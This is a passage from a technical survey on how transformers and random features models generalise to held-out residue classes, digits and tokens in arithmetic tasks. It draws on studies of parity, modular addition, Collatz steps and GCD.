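The theorem that covers the parity example applies to random features models, which are two-layer networks where the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training changes only the output weights. With d input bits, a product of k bits typically appears in a random feature with a squared coefficient of around 1/dᵏ. Higher-degree products therefore have smaller coefficients, and the model needs larger output weights to use them. When gradient descent starts from zero, it finds the fit with the smallest output weights. As the number of features and then d grow, that fit approaches the minimum-degree interpolator.

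The theorem requires a target that depends on a fixed number of bits, and it restricts the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. With ReLU, a very common choice, Abbe and colleagues expect a weaker version of the bias. They also prove results for two kinds of linear network with one bit fixed in training, but these networks can only add weighted bits, so they cannot compute the product a₀·b₀.

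The evidence for transformers is experimental. In Abbe and colleagues' experiments, transformers in which every position can draw on every other came very close to the minimum-degree interpolator on three functions of 15 bits. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, note that evidence for this preference for low-degree functions was limited to experiments and much simpler designs. They prove a guarantee for transformers that learn low-degree functions, but it assumes an idealised training procedure and does not address a region missing from training.

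Some model designs depart from the rule. Abbe and colleagues repeated the two-bit parity task, with one bit fixed at +1, in transformers with causal attention, where each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, as in GPT-style language models. They measured a leak α, the weight on a₀b₀ when the two candidate fits are mixed as (1−α)·b₀ + α·a₀b₀. When the models had no position information, α was near zero for most placements of the two bits among 16 positions, but averaged 0.55 for one placement and 0.47 for another.

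These two leaks would produce opposite scores. For odd a, the mixture equals (1−2α)·b₀, which is −0.10·b₀ for a leak of α = 0.55 and +0.06·b₀ for α = 0.47. Only the first has the right sign, so if we round each output to the nearer of +1 and −1, the first averaged function scores 100% on odd a and the second scores 0%. Two nearly identical functions can therefore have completely different accuracies. When Abbe and colleagues put position information back, the leaks fell to 0.17 and 0.01.

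The number of irrelevant bits also mattered. On four-bit parity with one bit fixed, the ordinary transformer almost recovered the true function when the input contained only those four bits. When the input also contained a few irrelevant bits, the transformer fit the lower-degree function instead.

A different line of theory measures simplicity by sensitivity, or how readily the output changes when a single bit flips. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers favour low-sensitivity functions when inputs are long enough. The theory predicts that transformers should be effectively unable to learn FIRST, a function that depends only on the first bit, but in the paper's experiments they learned it at practical input lengths. A bias proven for the start of training, or for very long inputs, therefore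 doesn't reliably predict how a small trained network will behave.

### Inputs with more than two values

The numbers in a residue test with modulus 7 take seven values, not two. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) found in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* that when inputs take more than two values, whether the minimum-degree result holds depends on how they are encoded.

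The result still holds for random features models if the inputs are roots of unity, evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. With modulus 7, each remainder becomes one of seven points, and multiplying two points adds their angles. Addition modulo 7 therefore becomes a product, just as parity did. With modulus 2 the points are +1 and −1, so the binary case uses the same encoding with the smallest modulus.

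The theorem gives a more hopeful prediction for a residue split than for the parity example. Suppose the task is addition modulo 7 and training leaves out a ≡ 3. Any other polynomial that fits the training data differs from the correct product by a polynomial that is zero at all six remaining values of a, and therefore has degree at least 6. The correct product has degree 2, so it is the lowest-degree fit, and a large enough random features model should answer the missing class correctly. In the parity example, leaving out one of the two classes made a₀ constant, so the lower-degree b₀ also fit the training data. The prediction depends on inputs that already encode each number's place on the circle. An atomic token for an excluded number does not provide this information if training has not adjusted it.

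The result can fail with plain integers, even on a trivial task. Pushkin and colleagues considered a target that always equals 1. In training, the first input x₁ is fixed at 1, and each of the other inputs has at least three possible values. The lowest-degree fit is the constant 1. With one activation function, a random features model instead approaches (2/5)x₁ + 3/5, which equals 1 in training but 1.4 when x₁ is 2.

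They also trained a transformer to multiply x₁ by x₂, with inputs of −1, 0 or 1, on examples where at least one of the two was always 1. The lowest-degree fit is x₁ + x₂ − 1. At one learning rate, the transformer settled close to a polynomial of degree 4:

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

For these inputs, the formula equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. This rule fits the training data perfectly because the smaller of 1 and x is x, which is also their product.

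| Unseen x₁, x₂ | Correct product | Lowest-degree fit | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The transformer's rule is arguably as simple as the linear one, though not if simplicity is measured by degree. It also keeps every answer within the range seen in training, while the linear fit goes down to −3. At a lower learning rate, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, but they did not appear to be approaching the linear fit. On the constant task, however, a transformer with integer inputs learned the lowest-degree fit. Minimum degree is therefore a good guide to a model's answers on unseen inputs for some encodings and tasks, but there is no general result for networks that receive plain integers.

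### Changing the preference

A designer who knows the structure of the task can change which fit the model learns. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) studied two-bit parity with one combination missing. In the running example, this amounts to leaving out the 2,500 sums in which both operands are odd, so the network sees odd values of a and of b, but never together. The lowest-degree fit is a₀ + b₀ − 1, which gives −3 for two odd numbers when the right answer is +1. In all five runs, an ordinary transformer scored 100% on the combinations it had seen and 0% on the missing one.

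Ma and colleagues then added an adjustable mask that favoured interaction between the two relevant bits, and the score on the missing combination rose to 100% in all five runs. A random mask left the score at 0%, so the extra adjustable numbers alone do not explain the gain. Setting up the same interaction through the transformer's starting weights also left it at 0%, because training did not preserve the pattern. Ma and colleagues call their method an oracle assumption because the designer must know in advance which inputs belong together. The result shows that transformers can produce the right continuation, but it does not show that they would find it from the examples alone.

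Chen and colleagues reach a related conclusion for simplified attention models, in which the strength of attention between two inputs depends only on their positions. If each position has its own learned code, the weights that link positions beyond the training length are zero after training. If the weights depend only on the distance between two positions, a weight learned from short problems also applies to the same distance in longer ones. Both models are biased toward low-degree fits, but "low degree" means something different in each because they build their functions from different components.

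Changing the data can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a tiny fraction of long problems to the training data greatly improved performance on long problems. They explain that even a few such examples can rule out an overly simple fit. In the parity example, a single training sum with odd a contradicts the rule that uses b₀ alone, although the network could still store that sum as an exception.

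## What happens when a residue class is held out?

In the parity example, one binary digit stayed constant throughout training. Holding out a residue class can have a similar effect on decimal digits, but only for some moduli. When each number is a single token, whole tokens are missing from the training data instead.

### Modulus and base

A number's last decimal digit determines its remainder when the modulus divides 10, so 10, 5 and 2 are the simplest cases. In the running example, holding out a ≡ 3 (mod 10) removes every training sum whose first operand ends in 3 (3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93). Shintani's lookup program, which assembles answers from single-column rules, would lack the ten units rules from 3+0 to 3+9 and fail on all 1,000 held-out sums. If it also used commutativity, it could get 3+5 from 5+3, because b may still end in 3. It would then lack only the rule for 3+3 and would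 score 90%.

If numbers ending in 3 are held out for both operands, swapping the operands of a training example can't supply the missing digit sums. The training data still contain those sums in the tens column, where 30+50 includes 3+5. A model that applied the same addition rule to every column could use them.

With modulus 4, the last two digits determine the remainder, because 4 divides 100 but not 10. Numbers with a ≡ 3 (mod 4) end in 3 or 7 if their tens digit is even, and in 1, 5 or 9 if it is odd. Holding out this class therefore removes 23 from the training set but not 13. Every digit still occurs in both the tens and units places, and only certain combinations are missing.

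Moduli 3, 7 and 9 share no factor with 10, so no fixed number of final digits determines the remainder. Holding out a ≡ 3 (mod 7) removes only 45 from the numbers ending in 5, and only 3 and 73 from those ending in 3. Each units digit still appears with at least eight of its ten possible tens digits. The training data therefore still covers every column rule, and the lookup program would score 100%. For a model that adds column by column, this test is no harder than a random split.

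| Barred class for a | Numbers barred | Held-out sums | Missing from the units place of a | Lookup | Lookup with commutativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mod 2 | 50 | 5,000 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 mod 5 | 20 | 2,000 | 3, 8 | 0% | 80% |
| 3 mod 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 3 | 0% | 90% |
| 3 mod 4 | 25 | 2,500 | no digit, only combinations | 100% | 100% |
| 2 mod 3 | 33 | 3,300 | no digit | 100% | 100% |
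| 3 mod 7 | 14 | 1,400 | no digit | 100% | 100% |
| 3 mod 9 | 11 | 1,100 | no digit | 100% | 100% |

Some moduli fall between these cases. Modulus 6 shares the factor 2 with 10, and the 17 numbers with a ≡ 3 (mod 6) are all odd. Holding them out leaves every odd digit in the units place, but makes each about a third less frequent.

If the held-out class is instead defined by the answer, such as a+b ≡ 3 (mod 10), both operands can still end in any digit, but ten pairs of units digits are missing from training, including 1+2 and 6+7. The lookup program scores 0% on the held-out sums even if it uses commutativity, because reversing 1+2 gives 2+1, which is also held out. If the held-out answers are those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, training again includes examples of every column rule.

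Whether holding out a residue class also removes a final digit from the training data depends on the base. In base 7, 17 is written 23 and 45 is written 63, and the class of 3 modulo 7 consists of exactly the numbers that end in 3. Holding out this class therefore removes 3 as a final digit in base 7, but removes no final digit in decimal.

### Experiments that remove a digit

There is little direct evidence on held-out residue classes. Apart from tests on binary digits, such as parity tests, the closest experiments exclude one decimal digit at a time. No published experiment appears to exclude a class modulo 3, 7 or 9 from decimal operands, or a whole class of answers from a network with one token per number.

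*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) trained a small GPT-style model on sums of numbers with up to three digits. The model wrote its answers either in the usual order or reversed, with the units digit first. Reversing makes the task easier because each digit of the answer then depends only on two operand digits and a carry. In separate runs, the researchers kept the digit 5 out of the units, tens or hundreds place during training, then tested the model on sums with a 5 in that place.

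| Place with no 5 in training | Answer order | Score on sums with 5 there | Score when training included them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | usual | 76.7% | 87.5% |
| Units | reversed | 66.0% | 99.9% |
| Tens | usual | 78.5% | 88.7% |
| Tens | reversed | 94.2% | 99.95% |
| Hundreds | usual | 83.5% | 91.8% |
| Hundreds | reversed | 85.5% | 100% |

Only the units rows test a simple residue split, in which the class of 5 modulo 10 is held out. Removing 5 from the hundreds place leaves a gap in the number range from 500 to 599. The units split produced the lowest score, but 66% is still far too high for a model that could not use a 5 there at all. The model must have drawn on other columns or on neighbouring digits. The paper suggests that the units place matters most because it receives no carry, so what a model learns there transfers to the other places.

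The reversed order lost 34 percentage points on the units split, while the usual order lost only 11, possibly because reversed answers lead the model to learn column by column, which works very well until a column rule is missing. The experiment does not test this explanation.

The same paper also removed randomly chosen numbers from the training sums. This is the closest available comparison to holding out a residue class for a modulus such as 7, because the digits of the removed numbers still appear in training. With reversed answers, the model scored 100% on sums involving the excluded numbers, even when 500 numbers had been removed. A class modulo 7 is more regular than a random selection, but holding it out removes no more column rules, so a model of this kind would probably handle it too.

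### One digit at a time

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) held out each of the ten digits in turn. Their problems add and subtract two to four single-digit numbers, as in 4+9−8+8=13, so each operand is one token. They removed every problem in which the chosen digit was an operand or the whole answer. The digit could still appear at the end of a longer answer, as 0 does in 5+5=10.

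Zeng and colleagues mainly asked whether a model could work out how to use zero. None of their models did, whether they had 800,000 weights or 124 million, and whether or not they had first been trained on English text. Two existing models with about a billion weights, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, did no better when given new, untrained symbols for arithmetic.

When other digits were held out, how well the model generalised depended on the digit's place in the range. It did best on 4, 5 and 6, less well on 2, 3, 7 and 8, and worst on 0, 1 and 9. In base 8, the hardest digits were 0, 1 and 7. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model can interpolate between known digits but cannot extrapolate beyond them. In support, they found that the embedding of a held-out middle digit was similar to the embeddings of more digits than the embedding of 0 or 9 was.

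These runs mix residue splits and range splits. Holding out 5 leaves neighbours on both sides, as a residue split does, while holding out 0 or 9 shortens the range at one end. Every operand is below 10, so each class modulo 10 contains just one number, and the experiment does not test whether a model would cope with losing a class that has members throughout a longer range.

Zeng and colleagues separated errors on missing answers from errors on missing operands, using one training run per digit. For operand errors, they checked whether the wrong answer would have been right if another digit had replaced the missing one.

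| Held-out digit | Most common substitute as an answer | Most common substitute as an operand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 (59% of errors) | 4 (41% of errors) |
| 1 | 0 (35%) | 3 (59%) |
| 2 | 3 (71%) | 3 (76%) |
| 3 | 4 (76%) | 4 (70%) |
| 4 | 3 (65%) | 5 (79%) |
| 5 | 6 (52%) | 6 (80%) |
| 6 | 5 (65%) | 5 (79%) |
| 7 | 8 (51%) | 6 (89%) |
| 8 | 9 (69%) | 7 (88%) |
| 9 | 8 (66%) | 6 (53%) |

When the held-out digit was the right answer, the most common error was always a number next to it. The model had evidently computed roughly the right answer, but did not output the digit that had never been a complete answer in training. When the held-out digit was an operand, the model usually treated a low digit as a higher one and a high digit as a lower one. It most often treated 0 as 4 and 9 as 6. A middle digit cannot be mistaken for one as far away, which may partly explain why middle digits were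 easier.

For some held-out digits, test accuracy rose over about the first 5,000 steps and then fell. Zeng and colleagues think that early in training, the model's small general errors sometimes cancelled the error from misreading the digit. In their account, accuracy dropped as the general errors disappeared and the misreading remained. A score taken early in training could therefore overstate how well the model had learned the digit.

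Including a few problems with zero in the training set made a large difference. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero, the model pretrained on English text scored above 60% on problems with zero, and with 1,024 it scored above 90%. A model without this pretraining needed roughly twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy. Zeng and colleagues had removed digits and mathematical symbols from most of the English text, but number words remained.

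### A missing operand with whole-number tokens

Suppose each number in the running example is one token and training excludes a ≡ 3 (mod 7) only from the first position. The number 45 still appears as the second operand, so a network that uses the same embedding in both positions can learn about it there. Of the 1,400 held-out sums, 14 × 86 = 1,204 appear in training with their operands swapped. A network that had only memorised the training sums and could swap operands would therefore score 86% on the held-out sums.

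Barring the class from both positions is much more severe. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* describes the difficulty in terms of matrix completion, which means filling gaps in a table from its known entries. Each entry of the addition table is a value for its row plus a value for its column. If the row for 45 is empty, the rest of the table doesn't determine that row's value, but a single entry such as 45+20=65 would. The paper points out that its model succeeded with missing numbers where matrix completion must fail. But the model read digits, which gave it information about each missing number that matrix completion lacked.

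With whole-number tokens, the network has no such information, and its highest possible expected score is very low. This argument assumes that the network stores its input embeddings separately from its output weights, so that using 45 as an answer does not change its embedding as an operand. The 14 barred symbols start with random embeddings, and no training sum uses them as input. Swapping the starting embeddings of 45 and 52 would therefore leave the rest of training unchanged.

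Adding each of the 14 barred symbols to a fixed number, such as 20, gives 14 different correct answers. Over random starts, though, the network is as likely to give any particular answer for one barred symbol as for another. Its probabilities of getting each of the 14 sums right therefore add up to at most 1, so its expected score on them is at most 1 in 14, or about 7%, however well it has learned addition.

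Training can also erase the random differences between the barred numbers' embeddings. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* explains that when a token is missing from a training batch, its embedding changes mainly through weight decay. Simple gradient descent multiplies the embedding of a token that never occurs by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the embedding shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size after 10,000 steps. The embeddings of the barred numbers all end up close to zero, so the rest of the network receives nearly the same input for each of them.

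A milder imbalance can also hurt generalisation. In the same paper, networks trained on modular tables with values of a split unevenly between the training and test sets fitted the training problems well. However, they generalised worse than networks trained on random or evenly balanced splits. The uneven split made some values rarer in training without removing them, which suggests that infrequent training can weaken a number's embedding even when the number is not fully held out.

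The 7% limit does not apply to a network that shares one vector between input and output. In the running example, 45 would still appear in training as the answer to 20+25, and the network might learn from this where 45 belongs among the other numbers. Something similar may have helped the middle digits in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, since their models still wrote a held-out 5 at the end of 15.

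### A missing answer with whole-number tokens

If training excludes every pair with a+b ≡ 3 (mod 7), 28 of the 199 possible sums never appear as answers. A network with one token per number chooses an answer by scoring every possible sum and converting the scores into probabilities. Each sum has its own vector of output weights, and its score measures how well that vector matches the network's internal result. Each training step raises the score of the correct sum and lowers the others. An excluded sum is never correct, so training only lowers its score.

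Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, identify a further problem. They prove that the output vectors of labels missing from training tend to move towards each other. For two barred answers, such as 45 and 52, their lemma bounds the distance between the vectors after one step of gradient descent:

new distance ≤ (1 − ηλ + ηr²p) × old distance.

η and λ are again the learning rate and the weight decay, r is the maximum possible length of the network's internal result, and p is the highest probability the network gives to either missing label on any training problem.

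The bound has two parts. Weight decay shrinks both vectors, and therefore the distance between them, by a fraction ηλ. The training examples push both vectors away from the internal results, and these pushes differ only because the two labels have slightly different probabilities. Lazić and colleagues show that this difference can increase the distance by at most a fraction ηr²p.

The vectors therefore move closer whenever r²p is smaller than λ. As a network fits its training problems, it assigns almost no probability to missing labels, so p approaches zero and the condition holds. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the distance then falls by about 0.1% per step and halves roughly every 700 steps. Even if the network correctly identified the held-out class as containing the answer, it would have difficulty distinguishing 45 from 52.

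The proof covers ordinary gradient descent, with or without random batches. Transformers are usually trained with AdamW, a more complicated optimiser, and for this case Lazić and colleagues rely on experiments. Their vocabulary included 100 tokens that never occurred in training, and the vectors of these tokens became much more alike than those of the others. The effect was strongest with layer normalisation, which limits the size of the network's internal results, as the lemma requires, but it occurred even without weight decay.

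### Repairs that work for logic

Lazić and colleagues tested the consequences on propositional logic problems. Each problem gives rules such as "if A then B", some facts and a question. The model writes out its reasoning step by step, then answers yes or no. The symbols have no fixed meaning, so replacing A with an unfamiliar symbol doesn't change the logic.

A standard ten-layer transformer did well with familiar symbols but failed when the test replaced even one of them with an unseen token. In its written reasoning, it left out the new symbol or put a familiar one in its place. Most of its mistakes were answering "no" when the right answer was "yes", because it had not written down a fact it needed.

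The researchers tried three changes, separately and in combination:

- **Copy attention** adds a direct path from the input embeddings to the output, so the model can repeat a symbol from the question without having to reconstruct it. With enough different symbols in training, this worked for one unseen symbol. Models trained with 600, 2,400 or 9,600 symbols all copied it well early on, but only the one with 9,600 still did so at the end. When every symbol was unseen, copy attention alone failed.
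- **Frozen embeddings** keep the random starting vectors, which are easy to tell apart. All the models then generalised to unseen tokens, and those with copy attention were more accurate or needed fewer training symbols.
- **Reset embeddings** give every token a new random vector every 100 steps. This worked throughout training if the model had enough different symbols, copy attention or both. When the resets stopped after 10,000 of 50,000 steps, the standard model's performance on unseen tokens collapsed. Models with copy attention still succeeded, except with the smallest set of symbols.

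These models used the same vectors for input and output, so collapse affected both. Freezing the vectors led to clearly worse predictions when the researchers trained small language models on ordinary text.

The problem also appears in released language models. The vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 models includes 99 unused tokens reserved for later purposes. Lazić and colleagues compared these tokens' vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and around 0 for unrelated ones. In the smallest model, with about a billion weights, the average similarity was 0.78 for unused tokens and 0.09 for ordinary ones. In the largest, with 27 billion, the averages were 0.24 and 0.01.

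When trained further on logic problems, the smallest model reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps if the symbols were letters or English adjectives, but needed about 5,000 steps if they were the unused tokens. Collapse is a likely cause, though letters and words also had an advantage because the model had seen them in earlier training.

All of these experiments use logic, so applying their results to arithmetic is an inference. The lemma carries over most easily, because it holds for any network that chooses among labels in this way and has separate output weights. It does not directly cover a network that uses the same vectors for inputs and outputs if 45 still appears as an operand, because training then also changes the vector for 45 when 45 is an input.

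The repairs are less likely to work in arithmetic. In a logic problem, the unseen symbol is part of the question, and the model only has to keep track of it. In 20+25, the answer 45 does not appear in the question, so copy attention cannot supply it. Frozen vectors would keep 45 and 52 distinct, but the network would still not learn from training which of them is the answer to 20+25. It would have to get that information another way, such as from problems that use 45 as an operand.

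Lazić and colleagues also ran a small study that resembles the digit case. They wrote each symbol as a string of letters, used every letter in training and tested the models on new strings. The models did well on new strings of familiar length and worse on strings even one letter longer. This agrees with the high scores for excluded numbers in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, where the model had also seen all the parts of each missing number.

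### Holding out coefficients instead of numbers

A different design tests new cases without removing any symbol from training. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) used problems of the form z = ax + by modulo 29. Each pair of coefficients (a, b) defines a different task, which gives 29 × 29 = 841 tasks. The model never sees a or b. It reads a series of worked examples, each consisting of x, y and z, and has to work out z for the next x and y.

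He and colleagues trained transformers on some of the tasks and held out the rest. They also held out some of the input pairs (x,y), but every number from 0 to 28 still appeared in training, so failures on the held-out tasks could not come from untrained tokens. The two hold-outs give three test sets. The results followed four patterns, depending on the number of training tasks and the share of input pairs in training.

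| Pattern | Trained tasks, new inputs | New tasks, trained inputs | New tasks, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | fails | fails | fails |
| In-distribution generalisation | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Out-of-distribution memorisation | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

A single test set would not reveal some of these differences. A model showing the third pattern, for example, can work out new coefficients from examples but cannot apply them to input pairs that were missing from training.

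Six-layer models began to solve new tasks when training included at least 256 of the 841 tasks. As they improved on new tasks, they got worse on the ones they had trained on. He et al. interpret this as a change of method, because a model can store a small number of tasks and recognise which one it faces, but with many it has to work out the task from the examples.

With 256 training tasks, accuracy on new tasks rose and then fell as training continued, so the researchers had to stop early to capture the peak. With more tasks, the fall disappeared. Their main results show the best of three runs with early stopping, so they are a better guide to what the models can do than to what a typical run will do. Models needed more training tasks with the larger moduli, 37 and 47.

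The models used two methods, one of which He and colleagues call ratio matching. It works only if the new input is a multiple of an input in the examples. Suppose a = b = 6 and the examples include x = 1, y = 2, z = 18. For the new input (2, 4), x and y are both twice as large, so a model can double 18 to get 36, which is 7 modulo 29.

The other method, modular regression, combines several examples. If (1,3) gives 24, then adding this example to the first shows that (2,5) gives 18 + 24 = 42, or 13 modulo 29. Four-layer models switched from ratio matching to modular regression as the number of examples grew. Two-layer models kept using ratio matching and solved fewer of the new tasks.

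The design tests new pairs of coefficients rather than a new class of them. He and colleagues chose the training tasks in groups of four, at the corners of rectangles in the grid of a and b, so a held-out pair could have an a and a b that each occurred in training tasks. For a true residue split, a researcher could hold out every task with a ≡ 3 (mod 7), where a is 3, 10, 17 or 24. This would remove 116 of the 841 tasks. Because a is never written down, the model would still see every token in training.

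Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, repeated the four-way design with models that estimate their own uncertainty. With 256 or 512 training tasks, the models solved new tasks on familiar inputs, whatever share of the input pairs they had trained on. They solved new tasks on new inputs only at the highest task counts, and their success depended on that share. The models' uncertainty about their weights fell sharply around when they began to generalise. Qchohi and Rossi propose this drop as a sign of generalisation that researchers can detect without knowing the right answers.

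*In-Context Algebra* (2025) uses tasks in which a token, such as the one for 45, has no fixed meaning. The tasks come from finite groups, which are sets with a single operation that follows rules much like those of modular addition. Each sequence assigns the tokens to the members of its groups afresh, so the model has to work out each token's role from the examples it is given. Its accuracy rises as it gets more examples. It also solved problems from groups with eight members that it had not seen in training.

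Even when training includes every token, success depends on which combinations are missing. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained a model on modular sums that could contain variables, such as c+3 after c=1. Training left out certain pairs of numbers in every form. If 1+3 was missing, for example, so were c+3 with c=1 and 1+c with c=3. The model still learned to answer the missing sums, as long as training covered at least about a quarter of all cases.

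*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) instead removed a 16-by-16 block from a modular addition table. A model with the same settings reached 100% accuracy when it trained on a random 80% of the table. Removing the block left about 92% of the table for training, yet the paper concludes from the result that even a network that groks may need to have seen similar cases. In a random split, almost every held-out sum has close neighbours in training, while a sum in the middle of the block has none. A residue split on one operand is closer to the random case because it removes only isolated rows.

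## Do models succeed and fail by residue class?

Suppose a network trained without the class of 3 modulo 7 gets 60% of that class right. The missing examples may explain the low score, but the network might also have scored poorly if it had trained on them. To find out whether classes differ in difficulty, researchers can train a model on all of them and score each class separately. The most detailed such study used a function more complicated than addition, and its models got some classes almost entirely right and the rest almost entirely wrong.

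### The long Collatz step

A Collatz sequence starts from any positive whole number and repeats one rule: halve the number if it is even, and replace n by (3n+1)/2 if it is odd. Mathematicians conjecture that every such sequence reaches 1. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers to jump ahead in the sequence. Their function, the long Collatz step, takes an odd number n and runs two loops:

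- Replace n by (3n+1)/2 until the result is even. This takes k steps.
- Halve the result until it is odd again. This takes k′ steps.

Charton, in *Mathematical Discovery*, works through the step for 11. The first loop gives 11 → 17 → 26, so k = 2. The second gives 26 → 13, so k′ = 1 and the answer is 13. A single formula covers both loops:

answer = ((3/2)ᵏ × (n+1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′, where 2ᵏ′ means 2 to the power k′.

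For given loop lengths this is a short calculation, but both lengths depend on n.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, one for each base from 2 to 57, with inputs and answers written as digits in that base. Each model trained on about 300 million random examples, with odd inputs up to 10¹². There are 500 billion such inputs, so few of the 100,000 test inputs had appeared in training. As in a random split, every residue class was present in training.

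Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. Models scored higher in even bases than in odd ones, and many of the odd-base scores were close to 55%, 71% or 81%. During training, accuracy jumped from one level to the next, and the levels were the same in every base. The models for bases 15 and 17, which both scored about 81%, failed on mostly the same inputs. Of 100,000 shared test inputs, both models got 80,997 right and both got 16,955 wrong.

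### Base 11, class by class

Charton and Narayanan sorted the inputs by their remainder modulo a power of two to find out which ones the models got right. With a large enough power, the models scored either above 95% or below 1% on nearly every class. The split is clear at modulus 16 for the base-11 model, which scored about 37% overall. All inputs are odd, so this modulus gives eight classes of equal size.

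| Remainder modulo 16 | Binary ending | k | k′ | Score in base 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0011 | 2 | 2 or more | below 0.1% |
| 5 | 0101 | 1 | 3 or more | below 0.1% |
| 7 | 0111 | 3 | 1 or more | 0.9% |
| 9 | 1001 | 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 11 | 1011 | 2 | 1 | 96.6% |
| 13 | 1101 | 1 | 2 | below 0.1% |
| 15 | 1111 | 4 or more | 1 or more | below 0.1% |

The model is almost always right on three residue classes and almost always wrong on five, so no class scores near the overall figure of 37%.

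Grouping the inputs by a different modulus would have hidden this pattern. With modulus 8, the class of 3 combines the inputs that leave 3 and 11 modulo 16, so the model would score about 48% on it. With modulus 7, the model would score about 37% on every class. Because 7 and 16 share no factor, each class modulo 7 contains inputs from all eight classes in the table in nearly equal numbers. A researcher who reported this model's accuracy only by remainder modulo 7 would conclude that classes make no difference.

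### Why the classes follow powers of two

The classes match the lengths of the two loops. The first length, k, is the number of 1s at the right-hand end of n in binary. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary, which ends in two 1s, so its first loop takes two steps.

The second length, k′, is harder to work out. When k = 1, n ends in 01 in binary, so n = 4m+1. The first loop turns it into 6m+2, and one halving gives 3m+1. If m is even, 3m+1 is odd and the second loop stops with k′ = 1. This happens when n is 1 modulo 8, so its binary form ends in 001. If m is odd, 3m+1 is even and the halving continues. Whether it stops after the next halving depends on one more binary digit of n.

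Charton and Narayanan prove that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of n determine both lengths. They also show that a given pair of lengths occurs for 1/2^(k+k′) of all odd numbers, which explains the accuracy levels. All the models learned the pairs in the same order, with the smallest k + k′ first.

| Pairs (k, k′) added | Binary endings | Accuracy with all pairs so far | Examples of bases that stopped here |
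|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 001 | 25% | 3 |
| (2,1) | 1011 | 37.5% | 11 |
| (1,2), (3,1) | 1101, 00111 | 56.25% | 5, 13, 19 |
| (1,3), (2,2), (4,1) | 00101, 10011, 101111 | 71.9% | 21, 27, 31 |

The base affects how quickly a model moves down this table. In base 32, the last digit of a number gives its last five binary digits, whereas in an odd base even the parity depends on all the digits. It is still unclear how the odd-base models identify binary endings. Charton and Narayanan tested whether transformers can learn to convert numbers between bases. Only 8 of 108 models reached 98% accuracy, and all 8 converted between closely related bases such as 4 and 8.

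The classes also depend on what the model has to calculate. When Charton and Narayanan asked only for the result of the first loop, the accuracy levels changed to 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on. That result depends on k but not on k′, so inputs that differ only in k′ now belong to the same class.

### The right calculation with the wrong loop length

Charton and Narayanan found that in over 90% of failures, the model carries out the right arithmetic but runs a loop for the wrong number of steps. Its outputs are therefore rarely nonsense, even on classes where it scores near zero.

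For the input 13, k = 1 and k′ = 2, and the correct path is 13 → 20 → 10 → 5. The base-11 model has learned only k′ = 1, so on inputs like this it stops after one halving. Here it predicts 10, twice the right answer. When k′ = 3, its prediction is four times the right answer. Such errors make up 37.2% of the model's predictions, which matches the share of inputs in the classes of 3, 5 and 13.

The classes of 7 and 15 fail differently because their first loop is longer than any the base-11 model has learned. When the first loop is too long, the models in the study usually run it for the longest length they have learned and then halve the result once. The result is still odd, so half of it is not a whole number and the output can only be close to that half. Depending on the base, this rule explains 80% to 95% of the errors on such inputs.

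Even the best models fail on particular classes. The base-24 model made 243 errors on 100,000 inputs and was wrong on every input where k was 11 or more. Most of its wrong answers were within 1% of the correct ones.

Exact-match scoring counts all these errors as equally wrong. For inputs congruent to 13 modulo 16, the base-11 model would be right with just one more halving, yet it scores almost zero. A score of zero on a held-out class may likewise result from a procedure with a single mistake.

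### Classes that depend on the base

In the Collatz study, the base determined how many classes a model learned but not which ones it learned first. Charton found the opposite in an earlier paper, *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023), after training transformers to find the largest number that divides two operands, such as 4 for 8 and 12. The operands went up to a million.

The base-10 model learned 13 of the greatest common divisors up to 100: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. These numbers have no prime factors other than 2 and 5, the primes that divide 10, so the final digits of the operands are enough to check whether they are divisible by them. When the correct answer was not on this list, the model gave the largest number on the list that divides both operands. For example, it gave 5 when the correct answer was 15. The base-2 model gave 1 in that case because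 it had learned only powers of two.

The multiples of 5 form a residue class, since they all leave remainder 0 when divided by 5. A model using base 10 learns to recognise them early, but one using base 2 does not.

Accuracy on random pairs again did not show most of the failures. A model that always answers 1 scores about 61% on random pairs, because that share of them have no common divisor above 1. Charton therefore added a second test set in which every answer from 1 to 100 is equally common.

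| Base | Accuracy on random pairs | Answers learned, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 11 | 61.8% | 2 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 |

The base-30 model is right on almost 95% of random pairs but has not learned 73 of the 100 answers.

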